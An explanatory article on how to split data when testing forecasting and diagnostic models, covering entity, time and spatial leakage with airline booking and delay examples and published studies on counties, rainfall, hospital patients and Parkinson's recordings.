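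Saeb and colleagues reply that a clinic diagnoses people who were not in the model's training data. If a study recruits at random from the target population, a held-out person is in practice no different from a future patient. With a row split, a model could appear to diagnose Parkinson's disease in a small study from the length of people's noses. They concede that an entity split can still give overly optimistic results if researchers keep adjusting a model after seeing its test results, and they recommend setting test data aside from the start or repeating the study.

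The reply is right on the main point. Little's evidence of low correlation between successive records doesn't justify the row split. The airline's noise was also unrelated from one day to the next, yet a route's earlier rows improved the forecast by revealing its lasting level. A clinic faces the mismatch he describes with each new patient, so the test should include it. His model justifies a row split only if future records will come from the same people.

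According to Varoquaux, an evaluation for new patients should estimate the error averaged over people newly drawn from the population, while an evaluation for patients already under observation should estimate the error for those particular people. He agrees that a diagnostic test must hold out whole people and a prognostic test must hold out later measurements.

Little's point about underfitting does matter in small studies. The 27% error in the activity data came from models trained on one person and tested on another, so it is weak evidence about a product trained on 30 people. *Whole blood gene expression within days after total-body irradiation predicts long term survival in Gottingen minipigs*, a later study of 24 irradiated minipigs, describes running both splits as current best practice, on the grounds that a row split overestimates performance and an entity split underestimates it.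 True performance need not lie midway between the two estimates, and in the simulation by Saeb and colleagues it was close to the entity-split estimate.

### New entities with and without history

A new product that launches tomorrow has no sales history, while one that launched a month ago has a few weeks of it, so forecasts for the two need different tests.

Janssens, Bogaert and Van den Poel (2026), in *TMAML*, classify forecasts by how much of the series' history they use. If the forecast covers the next H days, a *zero-window* forecast uses no past values of the series, only facts such as the product's category and the calendar. A *K-window* forecast uses K × H days of history. On M5, a dataset of American retail sales, H is 28 days and K runs from 0 to 3. They trained on 50 products, tested on 1,000 others, and scored only days after the training period, which makes this an entity-and-time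 split.

They compared their method with a naive forecast that uses the spread of the product's own recent sales, or of all the training products' sales if the product has none. On M5, their method's error was 7.4% lower than the naive forecast's when the product had no history, tied with it after one or two windows, and 1.3% lower after three. On grocery sales from Ecuador, the two tied when the product had no history, and the naive forecast was better after one, two or three windows. The best method can therefore depend on how long the product has been on sale.

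The effect is larger for models that rely entirely on past values. *RAID* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi et al., 2026) ranked 11 methods on nine datasets, first with each test item's history and then without it. The table gives the average rank of four of these methods, where 1 is best.

| Method | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM (decision trees) | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| Chronos (pretrained forecasting model) | 3.8 | 7.8 |
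| TimesFM (pretrained forecasting model) | 3.8 | 7.6 |
| RAID | 3.9 | 1.3 |

Chronos and TimesFM can't use product descriptions, so without past values they can't tell items apart. RAID is designed for this case. It finds items with similar descriptions and uses their sales patterns, but its lead over LightGBM here is not statistically significant. The decline of the two pretrained models is the more useful result, because someone who chose a model from the test with history could pick one that is close to useless on launch day.

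Janssens and colleagues acknowledge that the "new" products in their test are old ones with most of their history removed. Real launches may behave differently in their first weeks. An analyst whose data include real launches can test on those weeks instead.

### Questions to ask about the real forecast

Hornung and colleagues say that the test data should resemble the cases to which the model will be applied, and the training data should resemble the full dataset used to train the final model. *mlr3spatiotempcv* (2021), a paper on a software package for spatial data, gives similar advice and an example. Researchers who map fruit trees from satellite images want to identify the crop in fields they haven't surveyed, not in the rest of a field they have, so they should hold out whole fields.

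An analyst can choose a split by answering six questions about the forecast she will really make.

1. Will the training data include this entity? If so, keep its past in training. If not, hold out whole entities. The answer depends on how often she retrains the model, because a route that opened last month is new to a model from last year and known to one from last week.
2. Will the date fall after the training period? If so, train only on rows from before a single cutoff date and test on later ones. If figures arrive two months late, leave a two-month gap.
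3. How much of the entity's own history will she have? Give the model exactly that much as context in the test, even if the dataset holds more.
4. How closely will new entities resemble the old ones? A new shop in a familiar town is an easier case than the first shop in a new country. For the harder case, hold out whole towns or countries. For an airline, this means deciding whether to keep together a flight, a route or something larger.
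5. Which inputs will she have on the day? Remove the others from the test, whatever the split.
6. How many entities will the final model train on? If the test trains on far fewer, its score will probably be too pessimistic, and cross-validation with more folds will help.

If the answers vary from one forecast to another, she should score each group separately. Suppose 95% of the airline's forecasts are for existing routes, with a root mean squared error of 2.72 on future dates, and 5% are for new routes, with an error of 4.00. The combined error is 2.80, which is far too low for the routes the airline has yet to open.

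## Which entity should stay together: the flight, the route or the aircraft?

An analyst who holds out entities must choose which kind to hold out, because each airline record belongs to several groups at once. Some of these groups are nested. For example, flight 123 on 4 May is one departure of flight 123, which is one of the services on the London–Rome route. Holding out the route also holds out all its flight numbers and their departures, while holding out only the departure leaves the rest of the route in the training data.

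Aircraft and dates don't fit into this hierarchy. The table follows one aircraft through an invented day.

| Leg | Flight number | Route | Previous leg's arrival delay (minutes) | Own arrival delay (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 123 | London–Rome | none | 40 |
| 2 | 124 | Rome–London | 40 | 30 |
| 3 | 310 | London–Oslo | 30 | 20 |
| 4 | 311 | Oslo–London | 20 | 10 |

The aircraft serves four routes in a day, and other aircraft serve the same routes on other days. Statisticians call such groups *crossed*. Keeping all of an aircraft's rows together means splitting the rows for its routes between the training and test sets, and vice versa. The choice depends on what will be new when the airline makes the real forecast.

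### Final bookings of a future departure

Suppose the airline wants to predict how many seats flight 123 on 4 May will have sold by take-off, while the flight is still on sale. All three rows for that departure now have the same answer, say 139 seats, whereas each row in the first section's booking table had its own. A row split could train the model on two of those rows and test it on the third, as happened with the drone recordings.

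Splitting by recording date doesn't work either, because the rows from 6 and 20 April would go into the training data with the answer 139, which nobody knew until 4 May. The analyst has to split by departure date, so that each departure's rows stay together and every training departure is earlier than every test departure.

A departure is therefore nearly always new at forecast time. It leaves only once, and once the airline knows its final bookings, there is nothing left to forecast. An exception is the reconstruction of a past departure's lost records. The departure's earlier bookings can serve as context, but the departure itself can't be a training example. The route is usually familiar, because flight 123 may have left on hundreds of earlier days. Airlines have long used this history. According to *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the field, practitioners such as Adams and Michael at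 Qantas were already discussing in 1987 how to use booking data from similar flights.

*Dual-Temporal LSTM with Hybrid Attention for Airline Passenger Load Factor Forecasting* (Islam, Kabir and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network for Biman Bangladesh Airlines that combines both kinds of information. One input sequence contains a departure's own bookings, recorded daily from 30 days before take-off. The other contains bookings for earlier departures on the same route, at the same number of days before take-off. Both are legitimate on an existing route, but a new route would have no earlier departures for the second sequence.

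A split by departure date can still leak if the airline forecasts well before departure. Suppose the test departures begin on 1 May and the airline forecasts 14 days ahead. It makes the forecast for 1 May on 17 April, when it doesn't yet know the final bookings of departures from 17 to 30 April. The analyst should leave those 14 days out of the training data. If she also tests forecasts made 30 days ahead, she should leave out 30 days.

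An evaluator can make all the test forecasts from a single reference date. *Predicting the Skies* (Ehsani, Sergeeva and colleagues, 2024) did this with American Airlines data. It held out the latest three months, used the first day as the reference date, and masked booking figures from after that date with −1. A flight that left a few days later kept most of its booking record, while one that left two months later kept only its earliest bookings. The model also received figures for earlier flights on the same weekday, and it worked best with about five of them.

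The best version had a mean squared error of 2.93, compared with 4.45 for a standard neural network and 6.12 for ARIMA, a classical method for single series. The results cover 50 markets, each with flights on both sides of the split, so the scores don't apply to new markets.

The model also receives data on which fares the airline had closed to new bookings. Airlines close cheap fares partly because a flight is selling well, so later closures contain information about later demand. An analyst who copies this design should mask these later closures too, unless she wants to predict the effect of closures the airline has already planned.

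The same kind of split suits other targets that belong to a whole departure, such as the lowest price a flight will reach. *Machine learning modeling for time series problem* (2017), a study of when to buy a ticket, trains on flights that left between 9 November 2015 and 15 January 2016 and tests on flights that left later.

*Estimating the Booking Curve* (Abedini, Dhopeshwar and colleagues, 2024) used a random split for a similar task. A booking curve gives the share of a flight's total demand that has arrived by each point before take-off. Air France-KLM supplied 351,820 curves, each covering 30 time frames for one flight and one group of passengers, such as business travellers on round trips. The researchers put a random 80% of the curves in the training set and the rest in the test set.

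This split keeps each curve whole, so the model can't fill in one time frame from its neighbours. But curves for different passenger groups on the same departure can be divided between the training and test sets, and so can curves from the same route or date. If a departure has five curves and one is in the test set, there is a 99.8% chance that at least one of the other four is in the training set.

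The models used the month and the day of the week instead of the exact date, and these were by far the strongest features. Together they narrow a departure down to one of only four or five in a year of data for a route with one flight a day.

Abedini and colleagues report a mean squared error of 0.060 for the best model and 0.065 for a single decision tree. They didn't also run a time split, so it isn't clear how much higher the errors would be for future flights. They found that a random forest's error margins contained the true values about as often as intended, but they used the same random test set, so this doesn't show that the margins would hold next season.

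### Demand on a route not yet flown

New routes are a small share of the total. Signori's *Advancing Air Travel Demand Forecasting through Data-Driven Methodologies* cites industry figures of more than 22,000 city pairs with air service in 2019, almost 1,000 more than the year before. The number of new routes may be higher than this net increase, because some routes also closed.

A test of forecasts for newly launched routes needs an entity-and-time split, with the route as the entity. For example, to imitate a London–Athens service that opens in May, the analyst can hold out some routes, train the model on the others up to the end of April, and test it on the held-out routes from May onwards. She should also keep the held-out routes' earlier bookings out of the model's context, because London–Athens will have none.

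A missing history is different from a history of zeros. A dataset with a row for every route and day may show zero sales on London–Athens before it opened, although nobody could have bought a ticket. Gudavadze (2026), in *Hierarchical Empirical-Bayes Forecasting of Sparse Counts with Exposure*, handles this with a measure of *exposure*, such as the number of departures on sale. The estimated rate of booking requests on a route is a weighted average:

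rate = w × (route's own rate) + (1 − w) × (network mean), where w = S / (b + S)

S is the route's exposure so far, adjusted for the calendar, and b is estimated from all the routes. The weight on a route's own record grows as the route flies more, like the fraction in the simple sales model.

In one of Gudavadze's simulations, the network mean is 0.15 requests per departure and b is 8. A route that has flown once a day for 14 days without a request has a w of 14/22 and an estimated rate of 0.055. A route that has never flown has S = 0, so its estimated rate is the network mean. If the dataset wrongly recorded the 14 days before its launch as days of service with no demand, the forecast would be nearly two-thirds too low.

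Gudavadze tested the method on 400 simulated markets, with 14 days for training and 28 later days for testing. The score is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual outcome, so lower is better. The method scored 0.525, compared with 0.585 for a single rate shared by all markets and 0.731 for a separate rate for each market.

This split is by time, and every market has two weeks of exposure. It therefore tests the method on markets with few or no requests, but not on markets that have never had a flight. For a market with no past flights, the method's average forecast would be about the same as the single shared rate's, but its range of likely outcomes would be wider.

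The distinction also matters for *transfer learning*, in which a model learns from some series to forecast others with less data. *Beyond route-specific forecasting* (2026), in the *Journal of Air Transport Management*, empirically tests two such strategies for airline demand with short histories. As with new products, a route with a short history needs a different test from one that has never been flown.

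A later test period can include routes and airlines that were absent from the training data, as in *A Machine Learning Approach to Air Traffic Route Choice Modelling* (2018), where a route means the path an aircraft flies. The paper's method treats a new airline like the known one with the most similar cost per seat-kilometre. An analyst should score new routes and airlines separately.

If there are too few real launches, the analyst has to use established routes as stand-ins for new ones. Airlines keep routes that succeed, so the stand-ins probably have higher demand than a typical new route. They also have fewer connecting passengers than they did before direct service began. Until London–Athens opens, people travel through Rome or another hub, and the airline can legitimately use data on those trips. Cirium's *Traffic Fares Data Sheet March 2026* (2026) describes a product that covers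 both direct and connecting itineraries. For a held-out route, the analyst should use connecting traffic from before direct service began, if her data go back far enough.

### Delay of the next leg

In the aircraft's day above, each leg arrives ten minutes less late than the one before, because the schedule leaves some slack on the ground. Once leg 2 has landed, the airline knows it was 30 minutes late and can use that figure to forecast the delay of leg 3. But a row split may put leg 2 in the test set and leg 3 in the training set. The training data then includes leg 2's delay, which the model is supposed to predict, as an input for leg 3.

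The analyst should therefore keep each aircraft's chain of legs for the day together and split the data by date. If she cuts between two days, nearly all chains stay whole, and she can drop the few that run past midnight. She doesn't need to hold out whole aircraft, because the airline will fly mostly the same fleet next month.

If she uses cross-validation within the training period, she should keep all of a day's flights in the same fold, not just each chain, because a storm delays many aircraft on the same day. She should also use folds in date order if she wants to estimate performance on later dates.

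*FlightSense* (Shelke, Shelke and colleagues, 2026) shuffled flights instead. It used 7.07 million US flights from 2018 to predict whether a flight would arrive at least 15 minutes late. With 11 features such as the date, airline and route, the AUC was 0.732. Adding 11 more features, six of which describe the aircraft's earlier legs, raised it to 0.875, and adding weather data raised it to 0.879.

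They computed these features first and then randomly assigned 80% of flights to training, 10% to validation and 10% to testing. The training and test sets therefore share routes, airlines, aircraft and dates, and legs of the same chain appear in both. If a flight in the test set has a later leg that day, that leg has an 80% chance of being in the training set, with the earlier flight's delay as an input.

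It isn't clear how much the model gained from this. Shelke and colleagues removed the aircraft's registration before training, so the model could not easily match one leg to the next. It could more easily recognise bad days, because the month, day and origin airport together identify one airport on one date, and about 80% of that airport's flights on that date were in the training data.

They also computed each route's and airline's average delay rate from the full dataset, including the test flights. They call this leakage minor. That is true for a route with 1,000 flights a year, where one flight changes the rate by at most 0.1 percentage points, but on a route with ten flights, one flight can change the rate by ten percentage points.

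Shelke and colleagues acknowledge that their split doesn't test forecasts for later months and suggest training on January to October and testing on November and December. The rise from 0.732 to 0.875 is probably more reliable than either score, because both models used the same split. But the second model used deeper decision trees, so it may have gained more from the leakage. The earlier legs also don't account for the whole rise, because the other five new features are times of day and average delay rates.

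Some inputs can leak future information however the data are split. The "air time" in these records is the measured time from take-off to landing, so nobody knows it before departure, although Shelke and colleagues list it among the features known by then. The weather data are daily, so the row for a morning flight may include snow that fell that evening.

The previous leg's delay is a fair input only after that leg has landed. In this dataset, 27% of the flights that followed another leg had less than 45 minutes scheduled on the ground. For those flights, the airline could make a forecast that uses this input only shortly before departure.

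*Aeolus* (Xu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compares a random split with a split in date order on similar American data. The comparison used 287,845 flights from 1 to 15 June 2024 and seven models that predict whether a flight will arrive more than 15 minutes late. The average AUC was 0.639 with the random split and 0.582 with the date-order split.

Each flight has one row in this dataset, so neither split puts the same departure in both the training and test sets. Airlines, routes and flight numbers appear in both sets under either split. The random split also puts flights from the same day in both sets. The difference of 0.057 is therefore evidence of temporal leakage and doesn't measure how much a model gains from training on the routes it is tested on.

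It is also only a rough measure, because the time split tests the models on roughly the last three days, while the random split tests them on all 15. Those three days may have been harder to predict. Xu and colleagues could have checked this by testing the models from both splits on the same flights.

The increase in AUC ranged from 0.023 to 0.094, which changed the models' ranking. TabulaRNN, a neural network, came second of seven under the random split and sixth under the time split. Accuracy, the share of flights that a model classifies correctly, was higher on average under the random split but lower for three of the seven models.

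Xu and colleagues also tested models on chains of flights from all of 2024. They assigned whole days to each set, 193 for training, 72 for validation and 70 for testing, and each set included days from every month. They describe a chain as one aircraft's legs in a day but group the records by airline, flight number and date. The aircraft in the table above changes flight number at every stop, so it would have four chains of one leg each.

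Holding out complete days kept each aircraft's legs from the same day on one side of the split. But the test days were scattered among the training days, so the AUC of about 0.69 measures how well the models predict missing days in a year they were otherwise trained on. It may not hold for the following month.

### When the groups are linked

Sometimes two crossed groups both need to stay whole. Suppose an airline wants to predict delays for new aircraft on new routes. The analyst can link any two rows that share an aircraft or a route. She starts with one row, adds every row linked to it, then every row linked to those, and continues until none are left to add. The result is a *connected component*. She repeats this with the remaining rows and assigns each whole component to either training or testing.

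For example, suppose aircraft A flies London–Rome and London–Oslo, aircraft B flies London–Oslo and Madrid–Lisbon, and aircraft C flies only Paris–Berlin. The first three routes form one component, although no aircraft flies both London–Rome and Madrid–Lisbon. Paris–Berlin forms another. If aircraft C also flies London–Rome even once, all four routes become a single component and can no longer be divided between training and test sets.

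This happens quickly in large networks. If 1,000 routes had 1,000 links between random pairs, an average of two links per route, about 80% of the routes would be in one component. With 1,500 links, about 94% would be. Airline networks aren't random, but an aircraft based at a busy hub may link dozens of routes in a year.

Lavertu, Côté and colleagues (2026), in *Refnd*, describe a way round this problem for biological data. They link items that are more similar than a chosen threshold. If one connected component contains most of the data, they divide it into *communities*, with many links inside each and few between them. They assign each community to training or testing, then delete any training item that is still linked to a test item.

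One study tested a new splitting method on 11,059 peptides, which are short chains of amino acids, to predict how well each one stops bacteria from growing. The method removed about a fifth of the data, leaving about 8,870 peptides on average. The correlation between a neural network's predictions and the true values was 0.66 with a random split and 0.51 with the new one. For a simple linear model, it fell from 0.60 to 0.52, so the neural network no longer predicted better than the linear model.

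An airline would probably lose more data than this, because hub aircraft link so many routes. The analyst could instead hold out a fifth of the routes and a fifth of the aircraft, and discard rows that pair a training route with a test aircraft or a test route with a training aircraft. If every aircraft flew every route equally often, this would leave 64% of the rows for training and 4% for testing, the same as the entity-and-time split in the previous section. If she also held out the last fifth of the dates, only 51% would remain for training and 0.8% for testing.

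The best grouping usually depends on which links between rows matter for the forecast. An earlier leg's delay mostly affects later legs on the same day, so an analyst forecasting delays can group rows that share both an aircraft and a date. This produces many small groups instead of one huge one. For a demand forecast, she can usually ignore which aircraft flew, as long as she knows how many seats it had.

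### Near copies of a route

The clearest case of a near copy is a *codeshare*, where several airlines sell seats on one flight under their own flight numbers. If the dataset has a row for each number, a split by flight number can put the same physical flight in both the training and test sets. Cirium lists the operating airline, which flies the aircraft, and the marketing airline, which sells the ticket. The analyst should combine the duplicate records under the operating airline's flight number before splitting the data.

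Sales on a route and its return are nearly the same, because most people who fly from London to Rome later fly back. An airline that opens London–Athens will normally open Athens–London at the same time, and will have no earlier sales for either. A test of launch forecasts should therefore hold out both directions together.

Whether to keep routes from neighbouring airports together depends on which routes the airline already flies. Flights to Rome from Heathrow and from Gatwick, both near London, serve many of the same people. If the airline already flies to Rome from Heathrow and is considering Gatwick, it will have the Heathrow data when it makes the real forecast, so those data belong in the training set. If it has never served Rome from any London airport, the test should hold out both routes.

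The analyst can also apply the component method to near copies by linking each route to its return and to the same journey from neighbouring airports. She has to choose how similar two routes must be to be linked. Lavertu and colleagues recommend a threshold that makes the test items about as different from the training data as real new cases will be. An airline could check how many of its recent launches were to cities it already served from a nearby airport.

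### Totals that reveal the held-out route

Suppose an analyst removes every row of a held-out route but keeps the network's total daily sales as an input. If the total is 1,000 tickets and the other routes sold 880, the held-out route sold 120. A column with each route's share of the total leaks in the same way, because the other routes' shares add up to 88%.

Holding out several routes doesn't always hide their individual sales. If an analyst holds out London–Athens and London–Oslo, the total for departures from London reveals only their combined sales. But if the data also include total arrivals at Athens, and London–Athens is the only held-out route to that city, subtracting the other routes' sales from the Athens total gives the exact sales for London–Athens. The analyst can then work out London–Oslo from the London total.

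Totals by origin and destination determine the number of tickets on each held-out route unless some of those routes form a closed loop. Suppose the four routes from London and Madrid to Athens and Oslo are held out. Adding ten tickets to London–Athens and Madrid–Oslo and subtracting ten from London–Oslo and Madrid–Athens changes none of the totals, so the totals limit the four figures but can't determine them.

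A model may not do this subtraction exactly, but it can learn that a high total, given the sales on other routes, means high sales on the missing one. The analyst should recompute all totals, averages and shares from the training routes alone, which reduces the network total in the example to 880. In real use, the model would receive the larger total for the whole existing network, so growth rates or averages per route are often safer inputs.

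An airline planning a launch knows network sales only through last month. Signori describes a common type of airline model that takes the total demand between two places as given and divides it among airlines and itineraries. A researcher testing such a model on a future month should use a forecast of the total, because the airline would not have the actual figure.

Purchased data may depend on totals that the analyst never sees. Cirium describes its passenger figures as modelled. If a supplier adjusts its estimates to add up to a published airport total, each route's figure partly depends on the figures for the held-out routes, and removing the held-out rows won't undo that. The analyst should ask the supplier how it produced the figures before relying on the split.

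## How much does entity leakage inflate scores?

In published measurements, including the test entities in the training data raises a model's AUC by between almost nothing and about 0.2. Some of the largest increases also reflect temporal leakage, so they overstate the effect of entity leakage.

The difference between row-split and time-split scores comes mainly from dates, and the difference between row-split and entity-split scores comes mainly from entities. Both comparisons are imperfect because the splits usually have different test rows, which may not be equally hard to predict.

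### County incomes and the 2009 recession

Cerqua and colleagues ran 480 models on yearly data for 3,058 US counties from 2000 to 2019. Some models predicted income per head, and others predicted whether it would fall that year, which happened in 15% of cases. The main time split held out 2016 to 2019.

Random forests that predicted falls in income had an average AUC of 0.708 without temporal leakage and 0.759 with it. In forecasts for 2009 alone, the averages were 0.442 and 0.692, respectively. The leaky models used a row split, inputs from the year they were predicting (such as that year's average wage), or both. For each of these cases, the table averages the four random forests of that kind in the paper's appendix.

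| Split | Inputs | AUC, all years | AUC, 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time split | Earlier years only | 0.71 | 0.44 |
| Time split | Same year as well | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| Row split | Earlier years only | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Row split | Same year as well | 0.81 | 0.85 |

Across all years, each kind of leakage alone added 0.02 or 0.03, but the two together added 0.10. Same-year wages and benefit payments probably help a model infer the year, and a row split lets it learn from other counties' outcomes in that year.

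For 2009, switching to a row split was enough to raise the AUC from slightly worse than chance to 0.75. Nobody could have learned from earlier years which counties the crash would hit, but a row split puts most counties' 2009 results in the training data. Leakage doesn't explain the whole gap, though. The larger row-split tests have 4,710 rows, more than the number of counties, so they must include other years, which were probably easier to predict.

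The entity effect was smaller. The next table gives the AUC for the same task over all years, using only inputs from earlier years. The first figure in each cell comes from a test set of 10,836 to 12,110 rows, and the second from one of 2,448 rows.

| Split | Random forest | XGBoost (decision trees) |
|---|---|---|
| Row split | 0.749, 0.757 | 0.714, 0.724 |
| Counties held out | 0.758, 0.734 | 0.705, 0.686 |
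| States held out | 0.708, 0.713 | 0.697, 0.693 |

On average, holding out counties lowered the AUC by 0.01 for random forests and 0.02 for XGBoost. The best random forest in this table had counties held out, although Cerqua and colleagues write that the leaky machine-learning models all beat the others. With 2,448 test rows, an AUC has a standard error of roughly 0.015 even if the rows are independent, so differences this small could be due to chance.

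The effect is small partly because all these models received the county's income and recession record for the previous two years, whether or not the county was in the training data. As in the simple sales model, this context leaves less to gain from having trained on the entity.

### Neighbouring entities

Holding out whole states made more difference than holding out counties. It lowered the random forests' average AUC by 0.04, although XGBoost did no worse on average than with counties held out. In the forecasts of income per head, the mean squared error averaged 0.055 with either a row split or counties held out, and 0.066 with states held out.

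Cerqua and colleagues attribute the difference to spatial leakage, in which a model learns about a test county from similar counties nearby. This is plausible, but an unfamiliar state may also be harder to predict for reasons unrelated to leakage. The larger test set had only 602 counties, which may come from just a few states, so one unusual state could have shifted the result.

Spatial leakage can be stronger when one event hits many neighbours at once. In *Data Leakage Inflates Generalizability of Power Outage Prediction Models*, Essus, Vatsavai and Rachunok (2026) studied power cuts in US East Coast counties from 2018 to 2023. They kept 28 dates on which at least 40 counties had unusually many customers without power. A row split of these data puts about 80% of the counties hit by a storm in the training set, often including the neighbours of the test counties.

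The row split gave strong results. Holding out a whole state or a whole event instead lowered accuracy substantially, and the models often failed to beat a simple baseline. Holding out a state removes most of a test county's neighbours from the training data, but the same storm remains. Holding out an event removes the storm and keeps the counties, which is the test an electricity company needs if it wants to prepare for the next storm in its own area.

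The choice of target also affects how much a model gains from identifying the county. A rural county may have tens of thousands of residents and a suburban county hundreds of thousands, so a model that predicts the number of customers without power can reduce its error a great deal by identifying the county. Essus and colleagues therefore also used the percentage of customers without power, which removes much of this difference in size.

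### Rain at other stations on the same day

Alve, Mahmud and colleagues (2026), in *RainCheck*, tested this kind of leakage more directly. They used 618,650 daily records from 35 weather stations in Bangladesh to forecast whether at least 1 mm of rain would fall the next day, and how much. They compared three splits:

- a row split, with a random 80% of the records in training;
- a time split, with 1948 to 1999 in training and 2005 to 2014 in the test;
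- an entity-and-time split, with the same periods but different stations in training and test.

The table gives results for random forests and for a seasonal average, which forecasts what is normal for the time of year. Each station has its own seasonal average, except in the last column, where the average comes from the training stations as a group. AUC measures how well the forecasts predict whether it rained, and R-squared measures how well they predict how much rain fell.

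| Forecast | Row split | Later years, same stations | Later years, new stations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Station and date only, AUC | 0.889 | 0.835 | 0.832 |
| With recent rainfall, AUC | 0.883 | 0.879 | 0.877 |
| Seasonal average, AUC | 0.847 | 0.859 | 0.854 |
| Station and date only, R-squared | 0.193 | 0.080 | −0.010 |
| With recent rainfall, R-squared | 0.219 | 0.220 | 0.170 |
| Seasonal average, R-squared | 0.128 | 0.140 | 0.097 |

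Under the row split, the model given only the station and date appeared slightly better at predicting wet days than the one that also used recent rainfall. When tested on later years, the station-and-date model was worse than the seasonal average.

Alve and colleagues attribute this to the weather at other stations. Stations tend to be wet on the same days, and the median correlation between pairs is 0.51. In a row split, the training data contain about 80% of the other stations' records for the target day. A decision tree can isolate that date and predict rain if most of those stations were wet.

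To test this explanation, they gave another type of model, gradient boosting, the average rainfall at all other stations on the target day. A real forecaster could not know this average in advance, so the result indicates how much a model could gain from it.

| Gradient boosting, station and date only | AUC | R-squared |
|---|---|---|
| Time split | 0.849 | 0.081 |
| Time split, with rain elsewhere on the target day | 0.921 | 0.366 |
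| Row split | 0.867 | 0.164 |
| Row split, with rain elsewhere on the target day | 0.916 | 0.343 |

Under the time split, the extra figure raised the AUC by 0.072. Switching to a row split, without the figure, raised it by 0.018, a quarter as much. Under the row split, the figure added only 0.049, which suggests that the model already had some of the same information, though the two splits have different test days.

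A forecast can legitimately use rain at other stations if that rain has already fallen. When Alve and colleagues added the current day's rain at the other stations to their next-day forecasts, the reduction in squared error relative to the seasonal average rose from 9.1% to 13.1%. The leak came from the date of the figures, not from the use of neighbouring stations.

The difference between the last two columns of the first table is the effect of a new station. For wet and dry days, AUC fell by only 0.003 for the model with only station and date and by 0.002 for the model with recent rainfall. For rainfall amounts, R-squared fell by 0.09 and 0.05, respectively. A station's recent rainfall is a good guide to whether it will rain there tomorrow, but how much rain is normal also depends on the place.

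### The same test rows, with and without their entities

Keeping the test rows fixed and changing only the training data isolates the entity effect more precisely. Hendel (2026), in *Auditing Identity and Timing Signals in Operational Logs*, did this for hard drives, mortgages, ships, intensive-care patients and students using online courses.

Hendel selected about 20% of the entities and put roughly half of each one's rows in the test set. The first model trained only on the other entities. For the second, Hendel replaced some of those training rows with the test entities' remaining rows, keeping the numbers of positive and negative cases the same. Both models predicted the same test rows. The table gives averages over 200 repetitions, with gaps calculated before rounding.

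| Entity | AUC, entities in training | AUC, entities not in training | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care patient, old readings carried forward | 0.908 | 0.788 | 0.120 |
| Mortgage | 0.947 | 0.886 | 0.061 |
| Hard drive | 0.913 | 0.867 | 0.045 |
| Ship | 0.884 | 0.865 | 0.019 |
| Intensive-care patient, raw readings | 0.769 | 0.752 | 0.017 |
| Student | 0.588 | 0.586 | 0.002 |

The two rows for patients differ only in how Hendel filled in missing measurements. Hospitals don't measure everything every hour, so analysts often repeat the last reading until a new one arrives. The repeated number appears in many rows of a patient's data, so a model can use it to recognize the patient. Repeating readings this way increased the gap sevenfold.

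These gaps are larger than they would be in most forecasting tasks because every row of an entity had the same label, as with the drone recordings. For example, if a drive failed at any point, all its rows counted as failures.

This also affects Hendel's test on later dates, where the gap was still 0.041 for drives and 0.043 for mortgages with all training rows earlier than all test rows. A drive that failed in the test period was already labeled "failure" in its training rows, although nobody could have known this at the time. At least for the drives, the test therefore can't show that knowing an entity's real past inflates the score. An analyst makes the same mistake by splitting a departure's bookings by recording date with the final bookings as the target.

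Hendel also ran a true forecasting task, predicting whether patients would develop sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, within 12 hours. When each patient's hours were in both the training and test sets, carrying readings forward seemed to improve the AUC by 0.163. With whole patients held out, it improved the AUC by only 0.046, so the first split inflated the benefit more than threefold.

In a further test, the training data included a patient's earlier hours only if the outcome for those hours was already known. On average, including them did not raise scores. So in this task, the inflation came from hours that a real forecaster couldn't have used, rather than from the patient's presence in both the training and test sets.

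### Parkinson's voice recordings

*Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning* (Datta and Miranda Soberanis, 2026) reports a larger gap in a smaller dataset. The dataset has 195 voice recordings from 32 people, 24 with Parkinson's disease and eight healthy. A form of logistic regression used 22 measurements of each recording to predict whether the speaker had Parkinson's.

Researchers ran five-fold cross-validation ten times with recordings assigned to folds at random and ten times with each person's recordings placed in the same fold. They kept the model and all other settings the same and calculated the AUC in two ways.

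| Calculation | By recording | By person | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All folds pooled | 0.892 | 0.693 | 0.200 | 0.087 to 0.330 |
| Average of the folds | 0.899 | 0.723 | 0.175 | −0.021 to 0.371 |

The second interval includes zero. With only eight healthy people, a fold may contain one or two, so AUC can vary a lot between folds. The first method avoids this problem by pooling the predictions, then resamples the 32 people to estimate the uncertainty. But it doesn't retrain the models on each new sample, so its interval is probably too narrow. The evidence favours a real gap, but the size of the gap is very uncertain.

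The task here is to diagnose new people, not to forecast, so each person's recordings should be kept together. A forecasting model can also learn to recognise entities, but the size of the gap doesn't carry over, because a route's sales change every day while a person's status is the same in every recording.

The study's second dataset is somewhat closer to forecasting, because the outcome can change over time. It has 5,875 recordings from 42 patients, and the target is a symptom severity score. R-squared was 0.105 with recordings split at random and −0.037 with whole patients held out. For new patients, the model was no better than predicting the average severity in the training data.

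The model relied most on age, which hardly changes during a six-month study but differs between patients. Datta and Miranda Soberanis conclude that it had mostly learned to identify individual patients. They didn't test it on later recordings from patients in its training data, so their results don't show how well it would track a patient whose earlier scores a doctor already has.

### How typical these gaps are

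A survey of many datasets would give a better estimate of the usual gap, but little such evidence exists. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) measured several kinds of leakage across 2,047 public datasets, but tested entity leakage on only one, a dataset of clicks on online advertisements. Splitting by row gave an AUC 0.01 higher than holding out whole advertisements.

Most public datasets no longer have the columns that identify their entities, so Roth couldn't test them. The survey therefore doesn't show that entity leakage is usually small. Roth expects larger effects in medical and shopping data but didn't measure them.

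Some of the scores Roth treats as leak-free may contain entity leakage. The main experiments compare a leaky procedure with ordinary random cross-validation. If a dataset has several rows per customer but no customer column, random cross-validation already puts the same customers in both training and test sets.

The evidence on temporal leakage is a little broader. Roth compared random cross-validation with testing in date order on 14 datasets with real dates, matching the amount of training data. Random cross-validation gave an AUC 0.023 higher on average, but it was higher in only eight of the 14. In 92 datasets of exchange rates, where Roth expected no effect, the average difference was −0.006. The flight delays in *Aeolus* had a larger gap of 0.057, but that comparison was not adjusted for training size.

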